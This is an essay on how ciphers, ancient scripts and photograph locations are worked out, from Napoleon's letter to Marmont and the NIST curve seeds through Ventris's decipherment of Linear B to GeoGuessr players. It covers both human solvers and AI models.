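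The check is especially useful where the decoded text is not readable English. In the fifth line, the model could not make sense of the nine letters CONERTHTO. Eight of them come from first words of the expected kind, so the rule seems to hold there, and either Urquhart or the printer probably made a mistake. The last two letters could be the word "to", and "contrary to this usurp'd authoritie" would fit the meaning, but the letters do not spell "contrary to". One reader has suggested a noble family named Conerth. A reader who knows enough English and history can think of several repairs, but nine letters are too few to choose among them.

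The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, took the result as more evidence that AI is good at "searching and testing". Others have questioned where the ciphers came from. In the comments (KC and Robinson, 2026), KC quoted an unsourced Wikipedia claim that the British Library's 1653 copy of *Logopandecteision* lacks the Distich. kjfriedo replied that the National Library of Scotland has a 1653 copy that is documented as containing it. If so, the copies differ, and the Distich's absence from one of them doesn't refute the solution.

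The same reader examined scans of a 1652 copy of *The Jewel* in Glasgow and found the same nine unreadable letters. From the 159th number onwards, the words come from the page before the expected one. The Glasgow copy's page numbers are continuous around that point, so a missing or repeated page does not explain the shift. In November the codebreaker David Oranchak published a video showing how to verify both solutions, which appear correct to him. However, he had traced the Distich only to an 1834 edition and the Octastich only to a 1983 one, and he asked for help finding earlier copies. If an editor had added the Distich in 1834, historians would have to reconsider who wrote the prayer, but the numbers would still encode it.

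### Napoleon's letter to General Marmont

The key to an 1809 letter to General Auguste de Marmont had disappeared, unlike Urquhart's, which was in a book. Austria was preparing to attack Napoleon that March, and its territory separated Marmont's troops in Dalmatia from every other French army. Napoleon told his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send Marmont a letter in cipher giving the positions of all the French and allied forces. The surviving letter opens with a line of ordinary French, followed by 24 rows of numbers, letters and invented symbols.

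*Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved an enciphered letter in about six hours. Carter Church, an AI engineer who had never broken a cipher before, gave the model an image of the letter from a 1969 French military history journal. The message has 1,300 units (each a letter, a word or some other item of text) and uses 155 different signs. Common letters have several signs each, which hides their frequencies. The French historian Daniel Tant had already published a table of 33 letter values, which accounted for 435 of the units.

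The model first cut the image into rows and classified the hand-drawn marks by sign. It then kept Tant's values fixed and searched for the rest by simulated annealing. In this method, a program starts with a guessed key, makes small changes to it and keeps those that improve the score. It also accepts some changes that worsen the score, mostly early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre key that no small change can improve. The score measured how closely the resulting text resembled French, using the frequencies of groups of three, four and five letters in works by Victor Hugo and Alexandre Dumas and in Marmont's memoirs.

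Some signs didn't fit the surrounding French as any letter, so the model tried them as whole words, and 29 turned out to be words such as *de*, *que* and *général*. When a value made one passage read better, the model checked every other place where the sign occurred and kept the value only if it helped there too.

The calculation for a simple substitution cipher gives a rough idea of how much French the solver needed. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, the key would hold about 730 bits. At 3.2 bits gained per letter, which should be about right for French as well as English, some 230 units would be enough to find it. If each sign could instead stand for any of about 4,000 letters and words (12 bits), the key would hold 1,860 bits, and finding it would take about 580 units. The enciphered letter has more than twice that many, so a long enough search could probably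 have solved it without Tant's table.

Military history was more useful for finding and dating the letter than for reading it. Tomokiyo had listed it under 1807 and noted that Marmont was using a code of only about 150 entries in 1811, which suggested that the letter's code might be small too. The opening line mentions letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the month. Church used the deciphered text and Napoleon's order of 16 March to date the letter to late March 1809, about two weeks before Austria invaded Bavaria. He also compared the letter's account of the armies with other records.

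IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026) reports that Church repeated the analysis without the reference texts connected with Napoleon and Marmont, and the model arrived at the same reading. This is good evidence that those texts were not needed for scoring, but weaker evidence that the model could have reached the reading without knowing the history. GPT-6 Astra may well have learned from Napoleon's published correspondence during training, including the order to Eugène. A cleaner test would use a model trained without any text about the Napoleonic wars.

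We can be more confident that the reading is correct. In Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, Church says there is "essentially zero chance" that a wrong key would produce coherent and historically consistent text. Coherence alone is enough evidence here, since a single key has to produce sensible text from 1,300 units. Tomokiyo has accepted the solution and marked the cipher as solved.

### When the message is too short

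Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years, because AI has less data relevant to solving them. Without more data, a faster search cannot show which reading is correct if several fit the message equally well.

In 1574 Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, sent King Henry III a letter with one paragraph in cipher. According to Tomokiyo's blog Cryptiana (2026), the paragraph may have been too short to solve analytically. Sergey Ryabov then found a 1578 letter by Danzay in which someone had written the plain text in the margin. Comparing that text with its cipher was enough to reconstruct the system and read the earlier letter, so Ryabov did not need a better theory of French or a cleverer search. If the paragraph really was too short, an AI with excellent French would also have needed the 1578 letter or another like it.

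Old keys can help in the same way. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes a message in ADFGVX, a German First World War cipher that uses only those six letters. The sender fills a six-by-six table with the alphabet and the ten digits, then replaces each character with the letters that label its row and column. A keyword determines the table's layout. In prinz's example, the keyword HOUSE turns P into FX and R into GD. Solvers have a list of known keys from the war. *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the model found the solution with a historical keyword and then matched the message's contents to naval records from 1918.

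Better knowledge of the language can also compensate for a lack of text, up to a point. Klaus Schmeh, whose list of 50 unsolved messages included Urquhart's Distich, posted a 24-letter challenge in January 2020. A 22-letter one followed in August 2021. Both used the Playfair cipher, which replaces letters in pairs using a secret arrangement of 25 letters in a square. The second message was shorter than a published estimate of the length needed to leave only one solution. People posted possible solutions, but none was definitive.

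There are 25! ways to fill the square, but moving the top row to the bottom or the left column to the right doesn't change the cipher, so a key takes about 79 bits to specify. A solver whose knowledge of English leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty per letter gains 3.2 bits per letter, or about 70 bits from 22 letters, which is too few. If the uncertainty falls to 1 bit, the gain rises to 3.7 bits per letter, or about 81 in total. The formula is too rough for a margin of two bits to mean much, but it shows why the quality of the language model matters so much at this length. Earlier solvers had scored candidates using groups of at most six letters. Researchers who later took up the challenges expected the frequencies of eight-letter groups to be much more powerful.

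A solver may need to know the language even after finding the key. Klee (2026), in *The Farnese letter*, recovered the key to a letter that Cardinal Alessandro Farnese sent from Rome to the Pope's ambassador in Spain in 1542. The cipher is written in digits without spaces. Some codes have one digit and others two, and some stand for nothing. The first ten digits are 7345749035. Klee divides them into 73, 4, 57, 4, 9, 03 and 5, which gives *dopo la* ("after the"), with the 9 as a blank. But 7 and 3 can also be separate codes, for *n* and *m*, and only someone who knows Italian can tell that *dopo la* is the better reading.

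The 16th-century French cryptographer Blaise de Vigenère described a cipher designed to produce two readings. *Cryptiana* explains that the sender combines two plaintexts, and each step of deciphering returns one letter of each. The sender can then reveal one message without mentioning the other. Someone who recovers both texts still needs other evidence to tell which one the sender meant.

### A joke phrase and a clock

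In the last of these 2026 cases, knowledge about people was misleading. Elliptic curves are equations that computers use to sign data and protect connections. The US standards body NIST published a list of recommended curves in 2000, and two of them help secure much of the web, according to the cryptographer Valsorda. Each curve depends on a 20-byte "seed" that goes through a hash function, which scrambles the seed so thoroughly that nobody can practically recover it from the output.

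The seeds came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain how it had chosen them, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. Some people suspected that the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had generated the seeds in 1997 by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", though nobody remembered the exact words.

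This story gave searchers little reason to look for patterns in the seeds. If each seed was the hash of a sentence, its bytes would look random, and searchers would have to guess a sentence that someone at the NSA had found funny. The problem seemed to require unusually detailed knowledge of a few people.

According to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the joke. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary Unix random number generator, which the programmer had started from the clock. Claude may have seen the joke story in training, since it was public, but nothing in the question steered it toward the joke. The joke was misleading in a similar way to Rejewski's knowledge of the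 commercial Enigma machine, which led him to expect the wrong wiring for the entry drum.

The generator keeps a 48-bit number, called its state. At each step it multiplies the state by 25,214,903,917, adds 11 and keeps the last 48 bits of the result. Each step supplies one byte, so 20 steps make a seed. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) reports that the model recognised the generator from a pattern in the high-order bits. The model then recovered the hidden state by lattice reduction, a technique for finding small whole-number solutions to a set of linear equations. Lattice reduction works here because each state is computed from the previous one by a fixed multiplication and addition.

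Coincidence is very unlikely, and calculating the odds requires no information about the NSA. A seed has 160 bits, but someone who knows the generator can reproduce all of them from a 48-bit state. The chance that a random 160-bit string could be produced by the generator is about 1 in 2¹¹².

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, independently rewrote the procedure and confirmed the result, three years after announcing a reward for the answer. For the widely used curve P-256, the programmer had started the generator with 871,696,354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 in Unix time, counted in seconds from the beginning of 1970. The program took 20 bytes at a time, tested whether they gave a valid curve, and reached the published seed on its 1,842nd attempt.

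The finding also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds, or roughly 26 bits' worth of starting times. Valsorda generously allows the NSA to have picked any of those seconds and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, which adds four bits, for a total of about 30 bits of choice. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a technique for planting a hypothetical weakness, but it needed 70 bits.

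The solution still used knowledge of people, though of a much less personal kind than the joke. The multiplier 25,214,903,917 is part of a standard that programmers wrote, and there is no physical reason to prefer it. Programmers also habitually start generators from the clock and, by convention, count time from 1970. The year in the old story was correct for most of the curves.

A solver who had never heard of drand48 might have been able to recover its constants from the seeds. Valsorda lists ten published seeds from this generator, totalling 1,600 bits. The multiplier, the added constant and ten separate states total 576 unknown bits, so the data is probably sufficient in principle. The solver would first have to suspect a formula of this type, and the calculation would be much harder than the one Claude faced. The solver could then discover that the generator had started from several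 numbers close to 870 million, but would need to know about the Unix clock to recognise them as dates.

Valsorda's reconstruction yields 21 seeds that pass the known tests. Ten of them belong to published curves (five of NIST's and five others). Nobody has found a rule that explains why the other 11 are absent, and Solinas, who might have remembered, died in 2023. A bug may have made one of the tests give the wrong answer half the time, or the program may have used the same random numbers for another purpose in between.

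## Linear B, which was read, and Linear A, which was not

Clerks in Crete and mainland Greece scratched Linear B into clay tablets between about 1450 and 1200 BC. When the archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging the tablets up at Knossos in 1900, nobody knew how any sign sounded or what language the clerks spoke, whereas anyone who tackled Napoleon's letter to Marmont could assume that it was in French. Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered the script in 1952 and found that the language was Greek. He had sent his working notes, including his mistakes, to other scholars while he worked, so we can separate what he learned from the tablets from what he already knew or assumed.

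### Work on the tablets alone

Researchers could tell what most tablets were about before they could read a syllable. Chadwick (1970), a Cambridge classicist who worked with Ventris from the summer of 1952, explains how in *The Decipherment of Linear B*. Small vertical strokes separate the words, and many entries end with a picture sign and a number. Some pictures obviously show a man, a woman, a horse or a wheel. The numbers are decimal, with upright strokes for units and horizontal ones for tens, so a reader can add them up. Where the last number on a tablet is the sum of the others, the word beside it must mean something like "total".

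The words are written with just under 90 signs, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a system like Chinese, in which each sign stands for a word. Each sign therefore probably stood for a syllable, such as *pa* or *ti*. Anyone who knew how other peoples write could easily have deduced this, though many would-be decipherers ignored it.

Counting the distinct signs was difficult. We recognise an *a* in different people's handwriting because we know which letters exist, but a newcomer to an unknown script can't tell a rare sign from a sloppy version of a common one. The American scholar Emmett Bennett compared the variants and worked out which were the same sign. His 1951 edition of the tablets from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, contained the first reliable sign list. Scholars now refer to the signs by two-digit numbers based on his classification.

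Alice Kober, who taught classics at Brooklyn College, asked whether the words had grammatical endings. She noticed that the word for "total" had two forms. Clerks used one for men and some of the animals, and the other for women and the rest of the animals, so the language distinguished genders. She also found sets of three related words, in which a simple form had two partners that were one sign longer. One set of this kind runs:

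```
08-73-30-12
08-73-30-41-36
08-73-30-41-57
```

In the longer words, 41 replaces 12 before the ending. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains why such changes matter with the Italian word for "good", *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. A clerk writing in syllables would spell these *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. The last signs would look different but share the consonant *n*. Similarly, 12 and 41 probably share a consonant, although the three words don't show which one.

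Kober died in 1950, at 43. The BBC's *Alice Kober* quotes the classicist Thomas Palaima, who found a grid among her papers that had about a third of the signs right and believes she would have deciphered Linear B had she lived.

Ventris extended her method to vowels. Suppose Latin scribes had written in syllables. The masculine words *dominus*, *bonus* and *servus* would end in signs with different consonants but the same vowel, and so would the feminine words *domina*, *bona* and *serva*. Ventris could tell masculine from feminine words in Linear B because clerks wrote them beside the pictures of men and women. By September 1951 he had four pairs of endings, which form a small grid:

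| | Ends masculine words | Ends feminine words |
|---|---|---|
| First consonant | 02 | 60 |
| Second consonant | 12 | 31 |
| Third consonant | 36 | 57 |
| Fourth consonant | 42 | 54 |

Signs in the same row share a consonant, and signs in the same column share a vowel. If someone tells the solver that 12 is *so* and 54 is *wa*, the solver can work out that 31 is *sa* and 42 is *wo*. One more sound from each of the other two rows would complete the grid. From the grid alone, though, the solver could not tell whether 12 and 31 were *so* and *sa* or, for example, *ti* and *tu*.

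Ventris found other links in the clerks' spelling. One clerk had begun a name with sign 38 and corrected it to 28, and the erased sign was still visible in the clay. People usually confuse syllables that sound alike, so the two signs probably stood for similar sounds. Chadwick compares this to his own typing. He often hit W or R instead of E, and from enough of his mistakes someone could work out that these keys were neighbours and eventually reconstruct the keyboard.

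Counting also identified some of the vowels. In a script of this type, a sign for a vowel alone is common at the start of words and rare in the middle, where most vowels follow a consonant. Signs 08 and 61 roughly fit this pattern. Evans had noticed how many words began with them, but he thought one depicted a double axe and the other a throne, and decided that they were silent marks for religious and royal words. His knowledge of Minoan religion misled him, and a table of frequencies could have corrected the mistake.

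By February 1952 Ventris had placed about 45 signs firmly in a grid of 15 consonants and five vowels. A rough calculation shows how much such a grid is worth. Fifteen consonants and five vowels make 75 syllables, and there are about 10⁷⁷ ways to distribute them among 45 signs, so a solver with no grid would need 256 bits to find the right one. A perfect grid leaves only the order of the rows and the order of the columns unknown. That is 15! × 5!, or about 160 trillion possibilities, which takes 47 bits to resolve. The tablets could thus supply roughly 209 of the 256 bits. (Ventris's real grid contained mistakes, so he had somewhat less.)

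In the report's terms, the grid is structure, and a program with no knowledge of kings or nouns could have found much of it. It could count signs, compare endings, and work out which numbers were totals. It would have had more trouble with the pictures, which are already anchors of a sort because they link words to things without representing sounds. Chadwick remarks that scholars could conceivably understand some texts without knowing how to pronounce a single sign.

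### Three sounds and two towns

The remaining bits had to come from outside. The best source was the Cypriot syllabary, a later script used on Cyprus to write Greek. Scholars had deciphered it in the 1870s with the help of bilingual inscriptions. A few of its signs closely resemble Linear B signs, but most of the resemblances are misleading. The Oxford archaeologist John Myres used these resemblances to propose sounds for 32 signs, but only 11 of the proposals were right or nearly right.

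Ventris needed very few of them. In a note dated 1 June 1952 he assumed just three sounds. Sign 08 was probably *a*, because it began so many words. Sign 06 looked like the Cypriot *na*, and sign 37 was almost identical to the Cypriot *ti*. The grid then did most of the work. These are the parts of it that he used:

| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 | Vowel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant 6 | 37 | | |
| Consonant 7 | 41 | 12 | 31 |
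| Consonant 8 | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Consonant 9 | 73 | | |
| Consonant 10 | | 70 | |

If sign 06 is *na*, every sign in its row begins with *n*, and if sign 37 is *ti*, every sign in its column ends in *i*. Sign 30 is in that row and that column, so it must be *ni*.

Ventris then guessed that some of the words that recurred at the head of lists named towns, as in similar accounts from Ugarit, a Bronze Age city in Syria. Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which a clerk would have had to spell something like *a-mi-ni-so*. The only suitable word with 08 first and 30 third was 08-73-30-12, the simple form in the set of three above. Reading it as Amnisos made 73 *mi* and 12 *so*. The grid already had 73 in the *i* column, which supported the guess.

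Once sign 12 was read as *so*, every other sign in its column had to end in *o*. Another common word was 70-52-12. Signs 70 and 52 were both in that column, and 52 was also in the *n* row, so the word was *?o-no-so*, with an unknown first consonant. This was almost certainly Knossos, which made sign 70 *ko*.

So far Ventris had only place names, which often stay in use after the language that produced them has died out. But the longer forms of Amnisos now read *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*. These match the Greek for a man or woman of Amnisos, *Amnisios* and *Amnisia*, if clerks left off a final *s*. Scholars had long taken two other words to mean "boy" and "girl", because they appeared in lists of women with children. These now read *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, and experts on Greek dialects had already worked out that the oldest Greek forms of "boy" and "girl" must have been *korwos* and *korwa*.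 The word for "total" read *to-so* or *to-sa*, close to the Greek for "so much". This was good evidence for Greek because scholars had established the meanings from pictures and arithmetic before anyone had proposed these sounds.

A computer could probably replace two of these anchors, the town names and the Cypriot signs, by trying the possible orders of rows and columns and checking which produced Greek words. It could not replace knowledge of Greek. Someone who knew the sound of every sign but had no Greek vocabulary could read *ko-wo* aloud and guess from the pictures that it meant a child, but this would not work for most of the words on the tablets, which have no picture beside them.

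### An Etruscan theory and a tripod

Ventris had expected the language of Linear B to be related to Etruscan, which people spoke in Italy before the Romans. He proposed this in his first publication on the script, in 1940, when he was 18. The idea was reasonable, since an ancient tradition held that the Etruscans came from the Aegean. Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) quotes his description of the Greek theory as "the fantasy with most followers". In the spring of 1952 he was still looking for Etruscan endings, even though he had noticed a few months earlier that one group of words behaved almost exactly like Greek nouns in *-eus*. He introduced the note that solved the problem as "a frivolous digression".

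Evans had also ruled out Greek. He had found a tablet showing horses' heads, two of them smaller and without manes, and the word beside the small ones looked like *po-lo* in Cypriot signs. *Polos* is Greek for "foal", but Evans was so sure that the Minoans of Crete did not speak Greek that he rejected the reading. Knowledge of Cypriot spelling also misled scholars. Greek words on Cyprus very often end in the sign *se*, which represents a final *s*. The earlier Linear B clerks didn't write the final *s*, so the matching sign rarely ends a word in their script, and scholars wrongly concluded that the language could hardly be Greek.

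The false theory delayed Ventris but did not spoil the grid, because he had built it without assuming any particular language. This independence seems to me the most useful feature of his method, for a machine as much as for a person. A solver who is wrong about the people who wrote a text can still recover, as long as the structure found in the text does not depend on the mistake.

Other scholars had reason to be wary, because the spelling rules that Ventris and Chadwick proposed were so loose that it might be easy to find Greek in anything. Under these rules, one sign covers both *r* and *l*, the *k* signs also serve for *g* and *kh*, and several consonants disappear at the end of a syllable, so that *ka-ko* stands for *khalkos*, "bronze". Bennett told Ventris that he disliked this looseness, and Pierre Chantraine, a leading expert on the Greek language, raised the same objection while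 accepting the solution.

The answer came from Pylos. In May 1953 the excavator Carl Blegen wrote to Ventris about a tablet he had dug up the previous year and only recently cleaned. Ventris had never seen it. Blegen had tried Ventris's experimental sounds, which were still unpublished, on it himself, and the words agreed with the pictures:

| Word on the tablet | Meaning in Greek | Picture beside it |
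|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods (a form used for pairs) | a three-legged cauldron and the number 2 |
| *ti-ri-po* | tripod | a three-legged cauldron and the number 1 |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | with four "ears", or handles | a vessel with four handles |
| *ti-ri-o-we* | with three ears | a vessel with three handles |
| *a-no-we* | without ears | a vessel with no handles |

Ventris could not have adjusted his sounds to fit a text that was still under dirt, so this was a fair test, unlike rereading the old tablets. Some details still did not fit. One entry, for example, has a word in the form for pairs beside the number 1, which Chadwick attributes to a clerk's mistake. But he thought the odds against the whole agreement being accidental were astronomical, and it is hard to disagree. Two years later, Chadwick found the missing corner of Evans's tablet of foals in a museum storeroom in Crete.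 Its two lines began with the Greek words for "horses" and "asses".

The decipherment of Linear B is not quite complete. Judson notes in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that nearly a sixth of the signs still have no agreed sound. Most of them are rare, so there are few patterns from which to infer their sounds. Even a translated tablet can remain obscure. One from Pylos lists 14 women as "slaves of the priestess on account of sacred gold". Nobody now knows which priestess or what gold this means, because the clerk was writing for people who already knew and did not need to explain.

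### Linear A

The Greeks who wrote Linear B borrowed most of its signs from Linear A, the script the Minoans used on Crete from about 1800 to 1450 BC. Scholars still cannot read Linear A, although it shares about 60 syllable signs with Linear B. If those signs kept their sounds when the Greeks adopted them, which is likely for many but certain for few, a modern reader can pronounce much of Linear A and knows more about its sounds than Ventris knew about Linear B's when he started.

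Scholars have not been able to identify the language of Linear A from its sounds. A word that reads *ku-ro* appears at the foot of many lists, and the sums show that it means "total". Scholars still disagree about what this Minoan word is related to, even though its meaning is secure and its pronunciation is probably known. Etruscan has been in a similar position for much longer. Its alphabet is a version of the Greek one and is fairly easy to read, but Chadwick points out that no known language is close enough to explain the words.

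There is also much less text in Linear A. About 1,400 inscriptions survive, with about 7,400 signs in total, or roughly five each. Knossos alone produced about 3,500 Linear B tablets, and the first season at Pylos added 600. With so little Linear A, a solver finds fewer alternating endings and can be less sure of each one. Many of the Linear A inscriptions are also inventories, which contain few complete sentences. Variety matters as well as quantity. Thousands of Etruscan tomb inscriptions survive, but they have taught scholars little about the language because they repeat the same phrases.

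People still propose solutions. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) describes one by Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer who reads the script as an extinct Semitic language, an ancestor of biblical Hebrew. He says his breakthrough came in May 2026 from a formula that recurs in prayers. The blogger, who knows him socially, wrote in June that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were examining the claim. The American scholar Cyrus Gordon had argued for a Semitic language in 1957 but did not persuade many colleagues. A solver who can choose among the words of a whole language family, and can also reconstruct unrecorded forms, will find some matches in 7,400 signs whether or not the theory is true. A new inscription that made sense at the first attempt, as Blegen's tablet did, would be much more convincing than further readings of the old ones.

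The Phaistos Disk, a single clay disk from Crete with 45 different signs, is a more extreme case. Altuntaş (2026), writing in Arkeonews, reports that Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne assigned experimental sounds to all 45 signs and found that the text could closely resemble the language of Linear A. If he is right, the disk and Linear A record the same lost language, Minoan. Researchers would then have more evidence about the structure of Minoan, but they still would not know what any word on the disk means.

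For the Indus script, even the sounds of the signs are unknown. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) counts 419 signs on 2,290 objects, most of them seals, and the longest continuous text has 17 signs. There is no bilingual inscription and no accepted descendant of the language. A preprint claiming to have decoded the script has divided researchers, according to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026). The solvers of the 22-letter Playfair message at least knew that it was in English, and by that standard a convincing solution to the Indus script would need very good evidence from outside the seals.

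### Machines with and without a related language

A computer experiment has tested how much of Ventris's route a solver needs if it has the Greek. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, gave a program 919 Linear B words and a list of Greek words, without saying which belonged together. The program had no pictures, totals or town names to go on, and no grid. It did have four assumptions about how related languages differ:

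- Matching characters turn up in similar surroundings.
- Sounds rarely change their order within a word.
- Most words have only one partner.
- Related languages share a good part of their vocabulary.

The program began by treating every pairing as equally likely. A neural network learned from these pairings to turn Linear B spellings into Greek ones. A second procedure compared the network's output with the Greek list and chose the set of pairs that required the fewest letter changes overall. The network then trained again from scratch on the improved pairs, and the cycle repeated.

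When every Linear B word had a Greek equivalent in the list, the program matched 84.7 per cent of them correctly. Random pairing would match about one word in 919 correctly. In a harder test, closer to what Ventris faced, the Greek list held only 455 names of places, gods and people, and half of the Linear B words had no equivalent in it. The program still found 67.3 per cent of the possible matches.

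The result supports the view that the town names were helpful but not necessary, because a program given the right language can find the sounds of the signs by matching whole vocabularies. The result does not show that a machine could have deciphered Linear B in 1950. The program used words from a modern lexicon, after scholars had spent decades settling the spellings and removing doubtful cases. It was also told to try Greek, a possibility that Evans and Ventris had dismissed.

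The program depended heavily on its assumptions about language. Luo and colleagues removed these one at a time in a test that matched Ugaritic, a Semitic language, with Hebrew. The full program identified 65.9 per cent of the related words. It identified none without the preference for keeping sounds in order, and 8.6 per cent without the procedure that paired up whole vocabularies.

In a second experiment, described in *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020) built a program that could measure which of several known languages was closest to a lost one. The program also had to handle texts without spaces between words. They tested it on Gothic, an early Germanic language that scholars can read, so that they could check the answers.

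Success depended heavily on how close the known language was to Gothic. With no word spaces and no knowledge of the letters' sounds, the program's ten best suggestions included the right match 82 per cent of the time when it worked from Proto-Germanic, the reconstructed ancestor of Gothic. The figure was 21 per cent with Old Norse and 5 per cent with Old English, although both are Germanic languages like Gothic.

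This program also used some phonetics. For example, it treated *b* and *p* as similar because speakers make both by closing their lips, and languages often exchange such sounds. This is knowledge about human mouths, so removing it is a small version of removing a human model. Without it, the program still worked, but its score fell from 43.5 to 30.7 per cent in one of the Old Norse tests, where the texts kept most of their word spaces.

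Luo and colleagues' program correctly identified the relatives of Gothic and Ugaritic when it compared them with a range of languages. They then tried it on Iberian, a language of pre-Roman Spain that nobody can translate. Basque stood out slightly, but not enough to suggest a real relationship, and no other language did better. This agrees with the usual view that Iberian has no known relatives. The program did succeed with Iberian personal names, because a Roman bronze tablet lists Iberian soldiers in Latin letters. Using those names, it put the right match in its top ten between 60 and 75 per cent of the time. Much as with Linear A, scholars can sound out Iberian and recognise a few names, but they can't understand its sentences.

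### Translation without a dictionary

With enough text, a program can translate between languages without relying on words that sound alike. It assigns each word an embedding, which is a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The numbers work like coordinates. "Tuesday" ends up close to "Wednesday" because people use them in similar sentences, and both are far from "soup".

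The days of the week also cluster together in Spanish, and so do the words for food. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Alexis Conneau and colleagues used this similarity to translate words without supplying any matching pairs. Their program rotated the cloud of English words to fit the Spanish cloud as closely as possible. It found the rotation by training against a second program, which was trained to distinguish rotated English words from Spanish ones. When the second program could no longer do so reliably, the nearest Spanish neighbour of an English word was usually a good translation.

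The two clouds must have similar shapes, and often they do not. Anders Søgaard and colleagues reported in 2018 that the method found almost no correct translations between English and Finnish or Estonian, in which each noun has many forms. It became much more reliable when it started from words spelled the same in both languages, because these few words were enough to get the rotation roughly right.

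The method also needs far more text than survives in most lost languages. Luo and colleagues rule it out for ancient scripts because good embeddings require large collections and the decipherer typically has only a few thousand words. A known related language and a very large amount of text can to some extent substitute for each other. Linear A has neither, but if archaeologists found a Minoan library, the lack of a related language might matter much less.

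In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Different models assign different coordinates to the same sentence, so coordinates from one model are meaningless in another. The researchers trained a translator between two models' coordinates without having both models' coordinates for any sentence. From the translated coordinates, they could infer some of what the original documents were about. The models had probably learned from similar collections of human writing, so the result is weaker evidence of how well this would work with a system trained on something else.

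These methods work because texts in both languages describe the same world. Weeks have seven days in both Madrid and London, and people in both cities eat soup. Such regularities produce similar patterns in any large body of text, and the patterns can be distinctive enough to match without any known word translations to start from. But someone must already understand one of the two languages. Even a perfect alignment of Linear A with the Phaistos Disk would only match words in one unknown language to words in another.

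An AI that had never seen human language would need something else it already understood to relate the text to. With enough text, its knowledge of the physical world might help it work out part of the vocabulary, such as numbers, seasons and the names of common materials. That knowledge would help less with words for social roles, such as that of the priestess at Pylos.

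## Finding where a photograph was taken

A photograph of a country road usually shows both man-made things, such as signs and fences, and natural ones, such as plants, rock and sunlight. People use both to work out where the photograph was taken. Some of the best records of how they do it come from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a scene from Google Street View and mark its location on a world map.

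*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected written reasoning about 500 scenes from three top players, including the 2025 world champion. The players usually started with a large region and narrowed it down. One player was certain that a scene was in Argentina and thought it was probably in the mountains of Córdoba. The player then compared the angles of a ridge and a road with the map and found a road that fitted, Provincial Route 1 in San Luis. Fact-checkers similarly match landmarks, road layouts and landforms with satellite maps to confirm the exact coordinates, according to *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test of six AI models and tools by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻.

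### People's works and nature

The players cited infrastructure more often than anything else, and much of it was small roadside equipment. Short bollards with a black cap and a vertical reflector stand beside roads in Austria and the former Yugoslavia. Yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge point to Panama. Norway marks the outer edges of some roads with long dashes, while Sweden uses short ones.

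Other clues come from the car that took the pictures. Willison (2025) quotes a competitive player, SamPatt, who says that Google's cameras have improved over several generations and that most countries have pictures from only one or two generations. In Nigeria and Tunisia, another car follows the camera car. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that joins the pictures left large rifts in the sky. Nobody could work out these facts by reasoning about the countries themselves. SamPatt learns road lines, poles and bollards from hundreds of flashcards.

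| Facts about people's works | Facts about nature |
|---|---|
| Scripts and languages on signs | Wild plants |
| Road lines, bollards, poles and bridges | Soil and rock |
| Number plates and the side of the road people drive on | Mountains and coastlines |
| Styles of building | Climate and snow |
| Quirks of the camera car | The height and direction of the sun |

Some clues depend on both the natural environment and human decisions. A vineyard needs the right climate and someone to plant it. Snow poles depend on the weather and on which type of pole the road authority chose.

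*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that people and AI models both found signs and language very helpful. They often used vegetation too, but it was harder to interpret. Solvers used light and shadow to guess the hemisphere, because outside the tropics the midday sun is to the south in the northern hemisphere and to the north in the southern hemisphere. This requires knowing some astronomy and which direction the camera is facing. GeoGuessr players can sometimes get the direction from an on-screen compass.

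### Sixteen bits to a city

Land covers about 149 million square kilometres, roughly 76,000 times the area of a circle with a radius of 25 km (1,963 square kilometres). Placing a photograph within 25 km therefore takes about 16.2 bits of information if every patch of land is equally likely. A player who knows that Street View has far more pictures of France than of Antarctica already has some of those bits.

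The black-capped bollard narrows the search to about 340,000 square kilometres, which gives 8.8 bits of information. The striped bridge gives 11 bits because it points to Panama, which is small. Someone who doesn't know which countries have these things can see them just as clearly but gets no information about the location from them. That person could still sort a pile of photographs by type of bollard and guess that each group came from one region. A single photograph with a known location would then be enough to begin placing its whole group.

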